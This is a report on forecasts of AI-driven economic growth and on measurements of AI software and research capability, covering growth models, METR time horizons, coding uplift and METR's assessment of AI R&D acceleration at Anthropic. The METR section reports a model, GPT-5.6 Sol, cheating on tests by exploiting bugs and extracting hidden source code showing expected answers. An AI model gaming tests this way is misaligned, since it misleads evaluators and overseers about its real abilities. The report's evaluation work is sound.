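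The calculation also covers only savings on existing work. It excludes new products, better quality and new kinds of work for people. The Penn Wharton modellers acknowledge that they leave out new products and quality improvements. The IMF limited its estimate to five years because the method doesn't capture how AI might transform the economy over a longer period.

Research is the most important omission. Cheaper tasks raise the level of output once, and growth then returns to its old rate. Faster research could keep growth higher for as long as the discoveries continued. Some models of explosive growth depend on AI automating research as well as production. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Acemoglu for claiming to cover AI's effects on the whole economy while dismissing the effect on research in a single sentence. It argues that even a mild change,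 such as more fields relying on computer-intensive methods, could double productivity growth.

In a 2023 estimate summarised by Cunningham, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy. Output then rises by 18% over ten years. When they add one percentage point a year to growth for faster research and innovation, output nearly doubles in 20 years.

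Leaving out research is a serious problem for Acemoglu's estimate but a smaller one for the survey's. Total factor productivity now grows by about 1% a year, so doubling its growth would add about 14 times as much as he allows for. The economists in the survey already expect productivity growth to reach 2.5% by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, more than double today's rate, and they still forecast GDP growth of only 3.5%. For GDP growth to reach 10%, AI would have to speed up research far more than those forecasts imply, or replace so much labour that machines could expand output without more workers.

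## The case for growth of 10 to 30 percent a year

Economists who forecast very fast growth mostly use the same theory as those who forecast slow growth, but change one assumption. In the standard theory, investment can add machines but not workers, so the workforce grows only as fast as the population. If AI and robots could do the work, investment could add labour too. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, consider this the main lesson of the research on explosive growth.

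### Labour that investment can multiply

Today a shortage of workers limits what extra machines can add. In a common textbook model where workers earn 60% of income, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 32%. Each machine then produces about a third less, and replacing worn-out machines takes a larger share of savings. Long-run growth therefore depends on the workforce and technical progress.

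If machines do all the work, doubling the machines doubles output. Output is then proportional to capital, which is the value of all machines, buildings and other equipment, and

growth = saving rate × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation,

where depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose people save 25% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and a dollar of capital produces a third of a dollar of output a year. Growth is then 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3.3%. The economy can keep this up without any more people or any new technology, but 3.3% is far from explosive. The table varies the output-capital ratio and the saving rate:

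| Output ÷ capital | Time for capital to produce its own value | Growth with 25% saving | Growth with 50% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 3.5 years | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| 0.33 | 3 years | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| 0.6 | 20 months | 10% | 25% |
| 0.92 | 13 months | 18% | 41% |
| 1.4 | 9 months | 30% | 65% |

The first row uses the ratio that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, assume for the United States today. At a ratio of 1/3, even an economy that saved all its output would grow by only 28% a year. An economy that saves 25% needs a ratio of 1.4 to grow by 30%. Automation must therefore make capital far more productive as well as replace workers.

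A robot that cost $50,000 and did work worth $70,000 a year would have a ratio of 1.4. But the ratio in the formula is an average that includes the factories, power stations and buildings that robots need. It equals the yearly return on capital before depreciation, since the owners of machines would receive all the income. A ratio of 1.4 would therefore mean a return of 140%, compared with the 11.5% that Korinek and colleagues assume for today.

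Falling prices could close some of this gap. Chips improve by about 30% a year for the same money. If every kind of capital improved that fast, the ratio on new investment would rise from 1/3 to 1.4 in about five and a half years. Buildings and power lines improve much more slowly, so in practice the rise would take longer.

### Machines that do research

New ideas also make capital more productive. Economists describe the discovery of ideas with an idea production function, which in its usual form is

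growth rate of technology = ν × R^λ × A^(φ − 1).

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and ν is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so the same effort produces slower growth as technology advances. Korinek and colleagues set λ to 1 and φ − 1 to −2.86, based on evidence that research has become less productive over time. With these values, each time technology doubles, it takes about seven times as much research effort to keep it growing at the same rate.

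Technology can then grow steadily at only 0.35 times the growth rate of research effort. Research effort has to grow by about 4.8% a year to sustain the model's normal rate of technology growth, 1.67% a year. In the model, it does so because the economy grows by 2% a year and the share of GDP spent on research rises by 2.8% a year. That share can't rise forever, nor can the number of human researchers keep growing faster than the population.

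Machine researchers would remove this limit. If they raised research effort a hundredfold and kept it at that level, technology would double in about 16 months. The next doubling would take more than nine years, because the easier ideas would be gone. Growth would stay fast only if effort kept rising. If effort grew by 30% a year, technology would eventually grow by about 10.5% a year.

Where machines do all the work, better technology also has a stronger effect on growth. Doubling the output-capital ratio from 1/3 to 2/3 raises growth from 3.3% to 11.7%, and doubling it again raises it to 28%. The extra output pays for more machines, some of the machines do research, and the research makes all the machines more productive. If research effort rises fast enough to outweigh ideas becoming harder to find, growth keeps accelerating. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and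 the Economy* (2026) illustrates this with growth of 2% in the first year, 8% in the fifth and 25% in the tenth.

In May 2026, when the article appeared, research statistics showed no such acceleration. The number of patents per American researcher had not clearly begun to rise, and drug approvals took as long as before. These figures are weak grounds for ruling out an acceleration, since discoveries can take years to show up in them. But the case for faster research still rests mostly on theory.

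### Epoch AI's GATE model

The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model connects growth theory to a model of how AI develops. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues, describes a feedback loop in which investment in chips, data centres and research on hardware and algorithms increases effective compute. Some of this compute trains larger models, which can do more kinds of tasks, and the rest runs copies of the AI as digital workers. These workers raise output, part of which pays for more compute.

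Users of GATE choose its inputs. The most important are the amount of effective compute needed to automate every task and how gradually tasks become automatable before that point. Others set the returns to hardware and software research, the physical limits on chip efficiency, and how sharply costs rise if the economy builds computing capacity quickly. Users also set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, scarce tasks limit output. GATE's default is equivalent to about 0.6, so tasks that only people can do hold growth back.

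Even so, Potlogea and Ho report that growth in world output in the model may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI has automated between 50% and 70%.

They then added three obstacles. AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research and so invest less, investors don't know how much work AI will be able to automate, and workers who lose their tasks can't move to other tasks. With all three obstacles, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, which is close to the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive around full automation.

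GATE's dates are much less credible. In its default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article that introduced the model, reports that even with conservative inputs the world would have enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. But the model assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, including physical ones that would in practice require robots.

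Some omissions make GATE too cautious instead. The model leaves out technical progress outside AI, so automated research can't speed up medicine or manufacturing. Epoch AI warns in its guide to the model that the results depend on the chosen assumptions and aren't its forecasts, and that the exact numbers are unreliable. Erdil, who started the project, said in a comment quoted by Cunningham that he didn't personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

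### How much investors would commit

The early boom in GATE depends on enormous investment. A single planner decides how much the whole economy invests and, by default, knows how automation will unfold. For 2025, the planner's optimal investment in AI was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres.

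Potlogea and Ho explain such high investment by the value of automating work. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could take over much of what they are paid to do. If full automation were worth that much each year, achieving it six months sooner would be worth $25 trillion. Assuming that investors are uncertain and that developers capture only part of the benefits lowers first-year investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far more than anyone invests.

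Edelman objected on Epoch AI's podcast that real investors would not commit so much so early. Her rule is that AI revenue can support about ten times as much investment, so the $20 billion of revenue in 2025 would support $200 billion, less than a hundredth of GATE's $25 trillion. Revenue would have to reach $2.5 trillion to support GATE's figure, which would happen in 2032 if revenue doubled every year.

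Her objection weakens GATE's forecast for the 2020s far more than its claim about how automation affects growth. Slower investment delays the compute needed to automate tasks, but the model would still produce very fast growth if AI automated half of all tasks later. Potlogea and Ho interpret the gap between GATE and reality partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, though they concede that investors may see something important that the model gets wrong.

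### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

In 2024, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published three growth scenarios that depend mainly on whether human work has a hardest task. In Cunningham's summary, tasks differ in how much computation they need, and AI can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. In the business-as-usual scenario, there is no hardest task, so people always have some work that AI can't do. In the other two, there is a hardest task, and AI can do it after 20 years in one and after five years in the other.

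If full automation takes 20 years, growth rises to about 18% a year, compared with about 19% in the five-year scenario, where output doubles every four years. The pace of automation therefore affects the timing of the boom much more than the economy's eventual growth rate. In the simple model above, growth of 18% with 25% saving would require an output-capital ratio of 0.92, almost three times the starting ratio of 1/3.

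Daron Acemoglu's low forecast is closer to business as usual over the next decade. According to AI Frontiers, he distinguishes easy tasks, where success is simple to measure, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or choosing whom to hire. He argues that without a clear measure of success, AI can only imitate the average person. Korinek thinks tasks vary continuously in difficulty and that AI will keep mastering harder ones as developers add compute. Both could be partly right for a long time, since current AI passes medical licensing exams while robots struggle to fold laundry.

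People who lose their jobs would not automatically share in such a boom. In the 20-year scenario, people still have jobs, but wages eventually fall by about 85% because machines can do the same work and nobody will pay a person more than a machine costs.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios to 2030

The September 2026 working paper by Korinek and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, covers a shorter period and leaves out robots. It uses three scenarios to trace what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy by January 2030, but gives no probabilities for them. All three start from the estimate that, in mid-2026, AI can affect 14% of all work and people use it for 10% of that 14%.

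| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI-assisted work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **GDP growth in the year to January 2030** | **2.4%** | **5.4%** | **15.4%** |
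| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Even in the substantial scenario, growth would exceed the 4.7% reached in the best year of the dot-com boom. The extreme scenario requires the share of work done with AI to rise from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years. Most of the difference between the scenarios comes from this share and from how much AI improves that work.

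Sevilla's rule of thumb is that automating another 1% of tasks in a year adds one percentage point to growth. The paper's results closely match this in the last year of the extreme scenario, when its adoption curves show AI spreading to another 13% of all work and growth is 13.4 points above its normal 2%. But the rule overestimates growth when AI is weaker. In the modest scenario, AI spreads to another 1% of work and adds only 0.4 points.

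Automating cognitive work alone can't sustain such a boom. Cognitive jobs make up 62% of employment in the model. If AI is involved in 30% of all work by 2030 and that share rises by 13 percentage points a year, AI would run out of new cognitive work in about two and a half years. After that, keeping growth above 10% would require robots or much faster research.

Research adds almost nothing to growth in the paper's scenarios. Even in the extreme case, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. The scenarios assume that research spending stays tied to GDP and that new ideas don't make AI better at automating work. Because of these assumptions, Korinek and colleagues say their estimate is probably a lower bound. An AI company that used automated researchers to build better AI could produce a much larger effect.

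The investment in the extreme scenario is harder to accept. By 2030, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Since capital normally equals 3.5 years of output, the extra capital is worth almost two years of GDP, and the economy has to build nearly all of it in three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues concede that their assumption about the supply of capital is more generous than historical saving would justify, but argue that companies can raise money for computing equipment worldwide and build it in a year or two. If investors were as cautious as Edelman expects, growth would be slower.

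The researchers also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. With the median answers as inputs, the model gives results close to the substantial scenario. By contrast, the groups that Karger and colleagues asked directly for a growth forecast gave a median of about 2.5%. The two surveys questioned different people, and the model adds many assumptions that the people surveyed for it never considered. Still, the gap suggests people may expect more from AI than their growth forecasts reflect.

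### Scarce land and energy

Land is the simplest physical limit, since investment can't make more of it. If land accounts for a steady 10% of income and machines for the rest, doubling the machines raises output by 87%. An economy with an output-capital ratio of 1.4 and 25% saving would at first grow by 27% a year, compared with 30% without the land limit. Growth would fall to about 21% after a tenfold increase in machines and about 15% after a hundredfold increase. The slowdown is gradual, and new technology could offset some of it. But if nothing can substitute for the scarce resource, its share of income rises and it slows growth much more. GATE lets users include such a resource, and it also limits computing based on the available energy and the heat that computers give off.

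Energy and materials could become scarce much sooner. At 30% growth, output becomes almost 14 times as large in ten years. Without greater efficiency, energy use would increase just as much. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) doubt that efficiency would solve the problem, because more efficient production leads people to produce and consume more (the rebound effect). They think growth on this scale could be catastrophic for the environment.

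This argument is a strong reason not to want explosive growth but a weaker reason to doubt that it will happen, because an economy can do great environmental damage before it reaches a physical limit. Growth of 30% a year would raise output to 3.7 times today's level after five years and 190 times after 20. Physical limits therefore make a long boom much less plausible than a short one.

### Political resistance

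Governments could prevent even a short boom by restricting AI or keeping it out of particular jobs. AI Frontiers gives the example of health care, where an AI that reads scans better than most radiologists still needs approval from regulators, a way for insurers to pay for it, and clarity about who is liable when it misses a tumour. Optimists reply that profitable technologies attract money and that rules eventually adapt. Earlier technologies took decades to spread, but AI could speed up its own adoption by doing some of the compliance work.

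That reply is more convincing about slow paperwork than about determined opposition. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is only 0.5% higher than without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. Pay for cognitive work as a whole falls by 31%. Many voters would therefore have good reason to oppose the automation behind the boom unless governments redistributed some of the gains.

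A government that blocked AI would also give up a lot of growth. After ten years at 15% growth, an economy is four times its original size, compared with 1.2 times at 2%. That difference would leave plenty of money to compensate the people who lose out, and it would put pressure on any country whose rivals allowed the boom. None of these growth models covers the political question of whether governments would pay the compensation early enough to prevent a backlash.

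## How much software work AI has taken over so far

The growth models depend on how much work AI can take over, which researchers have measured most closely in software. Forecasts of an Automated Coder before 2030 assume that skill on coding tests carries over to real engineering, but so far it has done so only partly. The best models have time horizons of many hours on METR's tests. Yet at OpenAI, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) still fail more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

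### How METR times and scores a model

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon after finding that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR combined three sets of tasks because no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. One set consists of 66 single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, while another consists of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. A program scores every answer.

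The curve that METR fits to the results is logistic, so the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length:

odds of success = (*H* / *t*)^*k*.

*H* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the length of the task and *k* measures how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so *k* is ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.58. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by a third. On the same curve, the model's 90% horizon is about seven minutes.

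### From four minutes to at least 16 hours

Lee (2026) traces the 50% horizon from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last two rows of the table come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
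| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours (interval: 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Between 11.3 and more than 270 hours |

METR initially estimated that time horizons double every seven months. Its revised test, Time Horizon 1.1, shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 to about 131 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months).

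Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which, starting in February 2026, would be complete by May 2028 at the faster rate and October 2030 at the slower one. Like Kokotajlo in December 2025, the post forecasts that the boost from reinforcement learning will fade and the slower rate will return in 2026 or 2027. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI forecasts, objects to extending the trend at all. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he compares it to assuming that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will keep doubling until college.

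### Why the highest values are unreliable

METR needs many tasks that a model fails to estimate the model's horizon. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but only five of its 228 tasks last 16 hours or more, so one extra success changes the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) adds that METR had to guess how long people would need more often for the longest tasks than for shorter ones. The uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

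Errors in the analysis are less serious. A correction METR (2026) explained in March lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop is a third of a doubling, or a little more than a month of progress.

Cheating is a much larger problem. METR (2026) considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Its estimated horizon varies by a factor of 24 depending on how METR treats these attempts, and METR considers none of the values reliable.

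None of this casts much doubt on the earlier rise from four minutes to three hours, because METR had many more tasks in that range. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she judged her forecast much too conservative, though she didn't take the exact number literally.

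### Tasks that a program can't mark

METR has begun to measure other things. Its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including one on conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results from a new set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set has more open-ended and much longer tasks than the original, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

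Progress remained exponential on some abilities, but the models did worse at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models are improving at this task, and METR rates the newest ones "borderline above the bar", whereas it rated those of a year ago "clearly below the bar". The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody can yet give a doubling time for hard-to-check tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on them will remain difficult to establish.

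Reinforcement learning may explain the difference. A developer can automatically reward a model for code that passes its tests, but can't easily reward it for choosing a good research direction, because the result may take months to appear. Much of an engineer's work is closer to choosing a research direction. Lee notes that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

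Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He quotes METR's own account that its tasks, unlike real ones, involve no other people or agents, seldom have limited resources and seldom carry a penalty for mistakes. He also criticises METR for timing a very small and unrepresentative group of people. These are strong objections to treating a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of any engineer's work, but they are weaker against the trend, since the same flaws affected the scores of earlier models.

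### Naam's evidence from inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues against the benchmark charts using records of what AI does inside the companies that build it. He starts from a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasters use such rules to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't measured. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double three times a year. A Benjamin Todd chart that Naam criticises puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours.

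He then uses the companies' figures for how often their agents succeed at research tasks of different lengths to calculate an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The estimates based on the index are 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI, and he puts the error in the original *AI 2027* scenario at more than a hundredfold. He also argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's real-world horizon has risen slowly.

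OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration*, gives success rates in March and October for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. The last two rows below are a rough check, calculated by applying METR's logistic formula to those rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | Twice as high |
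| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times as high |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times as long |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times as long |

The 80% horizon matches Naam's in both its October value and its slow growth, at a rate that would take about 19 months to double it. But the 50% horizon doubled in five months, not much slower than METR's trend. On OpenAI's figures, the gap is therefore growing quickly only if the standard is 80% success. The 80% result is fragile because it depends on extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had completed 33% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and the 50% horizon would hardly change.

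Google published figures for only one period, so they can't show whether its gap is growing.

OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers ask agents to do could also distort the trend, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The average success rate would rise more slowly than agents' abilities if researchers handed over more of the difficult work as the models improved, and faster if they learned to hand over only what agents do well.

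### How much later the gap would make the forecasts

Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, whereas OpenAI's researchers are specialists, and Naam accepts that a specialist might finish as much as ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the 33-fold gap at OpenAI shrinks to 3.3-fold, which is 1.7 doublings, or about seven months of progress at a doubling time of four months. Without that correction, the gap is five doublings, or 20 months. Naam correctly replies that his gaps are larger than tenfold, but either delay would move a forecast by less than two years.

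Slower growth in the 80% horizon would cause a much longer delay. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon reaches an eight-hour working day after five doublings. Agents get there in mid-2028 if it doubles every four months, and in 2034 if it doubles every 19 months.

An older METR finding counts against slow growth. Todd, writing before Naam, says METR rated its tasks by messiness and found that AI did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate, though none was as messy as original research. Newsroom America reports that people still disagree about how to interpret the difference between METR's tests and OpenAI's real tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work and welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests.

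### How much faster engineers work

A model that fails at half of its tasks can still save an engineer time. Coding uplift measures that saving, and the AI Futures Project prefers to use it to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. The measured values are low, however. In a METR study, experienced developers working on ordinary tasks in mature open-source projects were 19% slower with early-2025 models, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. METR's February 2026 follow-up found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2.

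Lifland and colleagues explain that METR thinks the newer result is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. This problem grows as AI improves, since people who rely on it don't want to do tasks without it.

Staff surveys avoid that problem but depend on people judging their own speed. *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity* (Becker, 2025), a workshop by a METR researcher, covers how unreliable such judgements are. At Anthropic, reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 by April 2026. Employees who used the company's strongest internal model later reported being about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

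At 12 times the normal speed, an engineer would finish an eight-hour day's work in 40 minutes. Faster coding alone can't achieve this. If an engineer codes for half the day and AI makes coding instantaneous, the whole job goes only twice as fast. People may also be counting work they would never have attempted without AI. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence when it investigated Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it did so because employees answered informal polls with little effort and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

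OpenAI asked 101 research staff what their team would give up to keep its coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of its people or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A team that would be equally willing to lose 40% of its people or its agents presumably expects to get as much done either way. If output is proportional to headcount, this means AI multiplies the team's output by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. These answers are opinions, and the true figure is lower if a team that loses 40% of its people loses less than 40% of its output.

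| Evidence | Uplift |
|---|---|
| METR, experienced developers with models of early 2025 | Below 1 (19% slower) |
| METR, follow-up published in February 2026 | 1.04–1.2 |
| Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research labour | 1.7 |
| OpenAI staff, implied by the headcount question | About 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | About 12 |

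The rows cover different models, people and kinds of work, so they don't show a trend. The largest values all come from employees' direct estimates of their own productivity. The two middle rows deserve the most weight for late 2026, because METR's trials used older models and METR considers its newer trial biased.

### Writing code and finishing software

The change looks even larger when measured by how much code AI produces. The amount of code written at Anthropic is still rising exponentially, according to thezvi, who adds that lines of code are a poor measure of productivity. Counting lines written by AI leaves out who decided what the program should do, how many attempts someone threw away and how long an engineer spent finding the mistakes. It also gives a thousand routine lines more weight than the ten the product depends on.

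Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would take more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may go into better products rather than more products, but much of it probably never reaches a user.

According to OpenAI's report, agents now do 5.7 eight-hour "workdays" for each researcher every day, 11 times as much as before. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. The median researcher's use would cost $2,400 a day at customer prices. But agents' work can look complete and still need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The clearest gain is in building experimental tools,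 which used to take several days and now takes one.

OpenAI still needs people despite its heavy use of agents. Its documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because the company hired more researchers. That growth followed a security incident in July and new priorities, so it is weak evidence about the employment of software developers elsewhere.

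### The milestones reached, and a test of the two views

AI now completes well-specified software tasks lasting several hours at least half the time. It can't yet write all code without help, since agents at OpenAI fail three quarters of the time at the code that runs and serves its models. The Automated Coder is further away, because Kokotajlo sets its threshold at an uplift of 20. A team with that uplift would give up 95% of its people before it gave up AI, while OpenAI's staff would give up 40% of theirs.

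Asking OpenAI's question again in a year would show which view is closer to the truth. If uplift is now 1.7 and uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo expects, the median answer should by then be close to 80% of headcount. If the doubling takes 20 months instead, the median answer should be about 50%.

A trial would be more convincing than a survey. An AI company could randomly assign real projects to teams with and without agents and compare how long they take to produce software that works in use. The trial would have to include every engineer, or those who depend most on AI would again drop out. It would also be expensive, because half the projects would go without tools that staff value highly.

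METR's expenditure horizon is a cheaper alternative. It is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement, and the AI is better value below it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and estimated their horizons at between zero and $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved speed by about 1% and 1.5%.

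Unlike a time horizon, the measure includes the cost of failed experiments. However, the human costs are very uncertain, and the contest has a clear score. If the fast view is right, the dollar horizon should soon rise from thousands to millions on projects where people have to judge the result.

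## Whether AI speeds up AI research, and what slower growth in compute would do

Faster coding doesn't by itself make AI improve faster, because research also needs good ideas and computing power for experiments. Around 2030, AI may speed up the research that produces better AI, while growth in computing power will probably slow as its cost becomes a noticeable share of the economy. A large enough speed-up in research could offset the slowdown in computing growth, so forecasts have to account for both.

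### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their work amounted to about two and a half full-time jobs, and METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

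Anthropic let them see benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic progress, headcount, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. The company withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

On METR's main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

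Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. This last figure may be lower, according to METR's explanations reported in Bot Mutiny, because Anthropic's earlier results were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The result also depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three, whose training ended between July and October 2026. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at the released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

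METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration. They thought diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power would prevent one unless some other input grew remarkably fast. Most of those who worked on the assessment now accept the estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration, though team members still disagree.

### Why the estimate rose within three months

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have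 been more informative.

In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. The card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put the figure at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. One or two strong results at the end of a one-year trend can change its slope considerably. The 1.7 estimate is also well inside METR's interval, so the estimates are closer than they appear in headlines.

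The difference matters because a dramatic acceleration has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

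### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

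Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests a competing explanation, that Mythos Preview may have used more compute than the trend because it belonged to a new and larger class of Anthropic models. The jump would then be temporary. METR's finding about training compute is strong evidence against this explanation, if METR read the data correctly.

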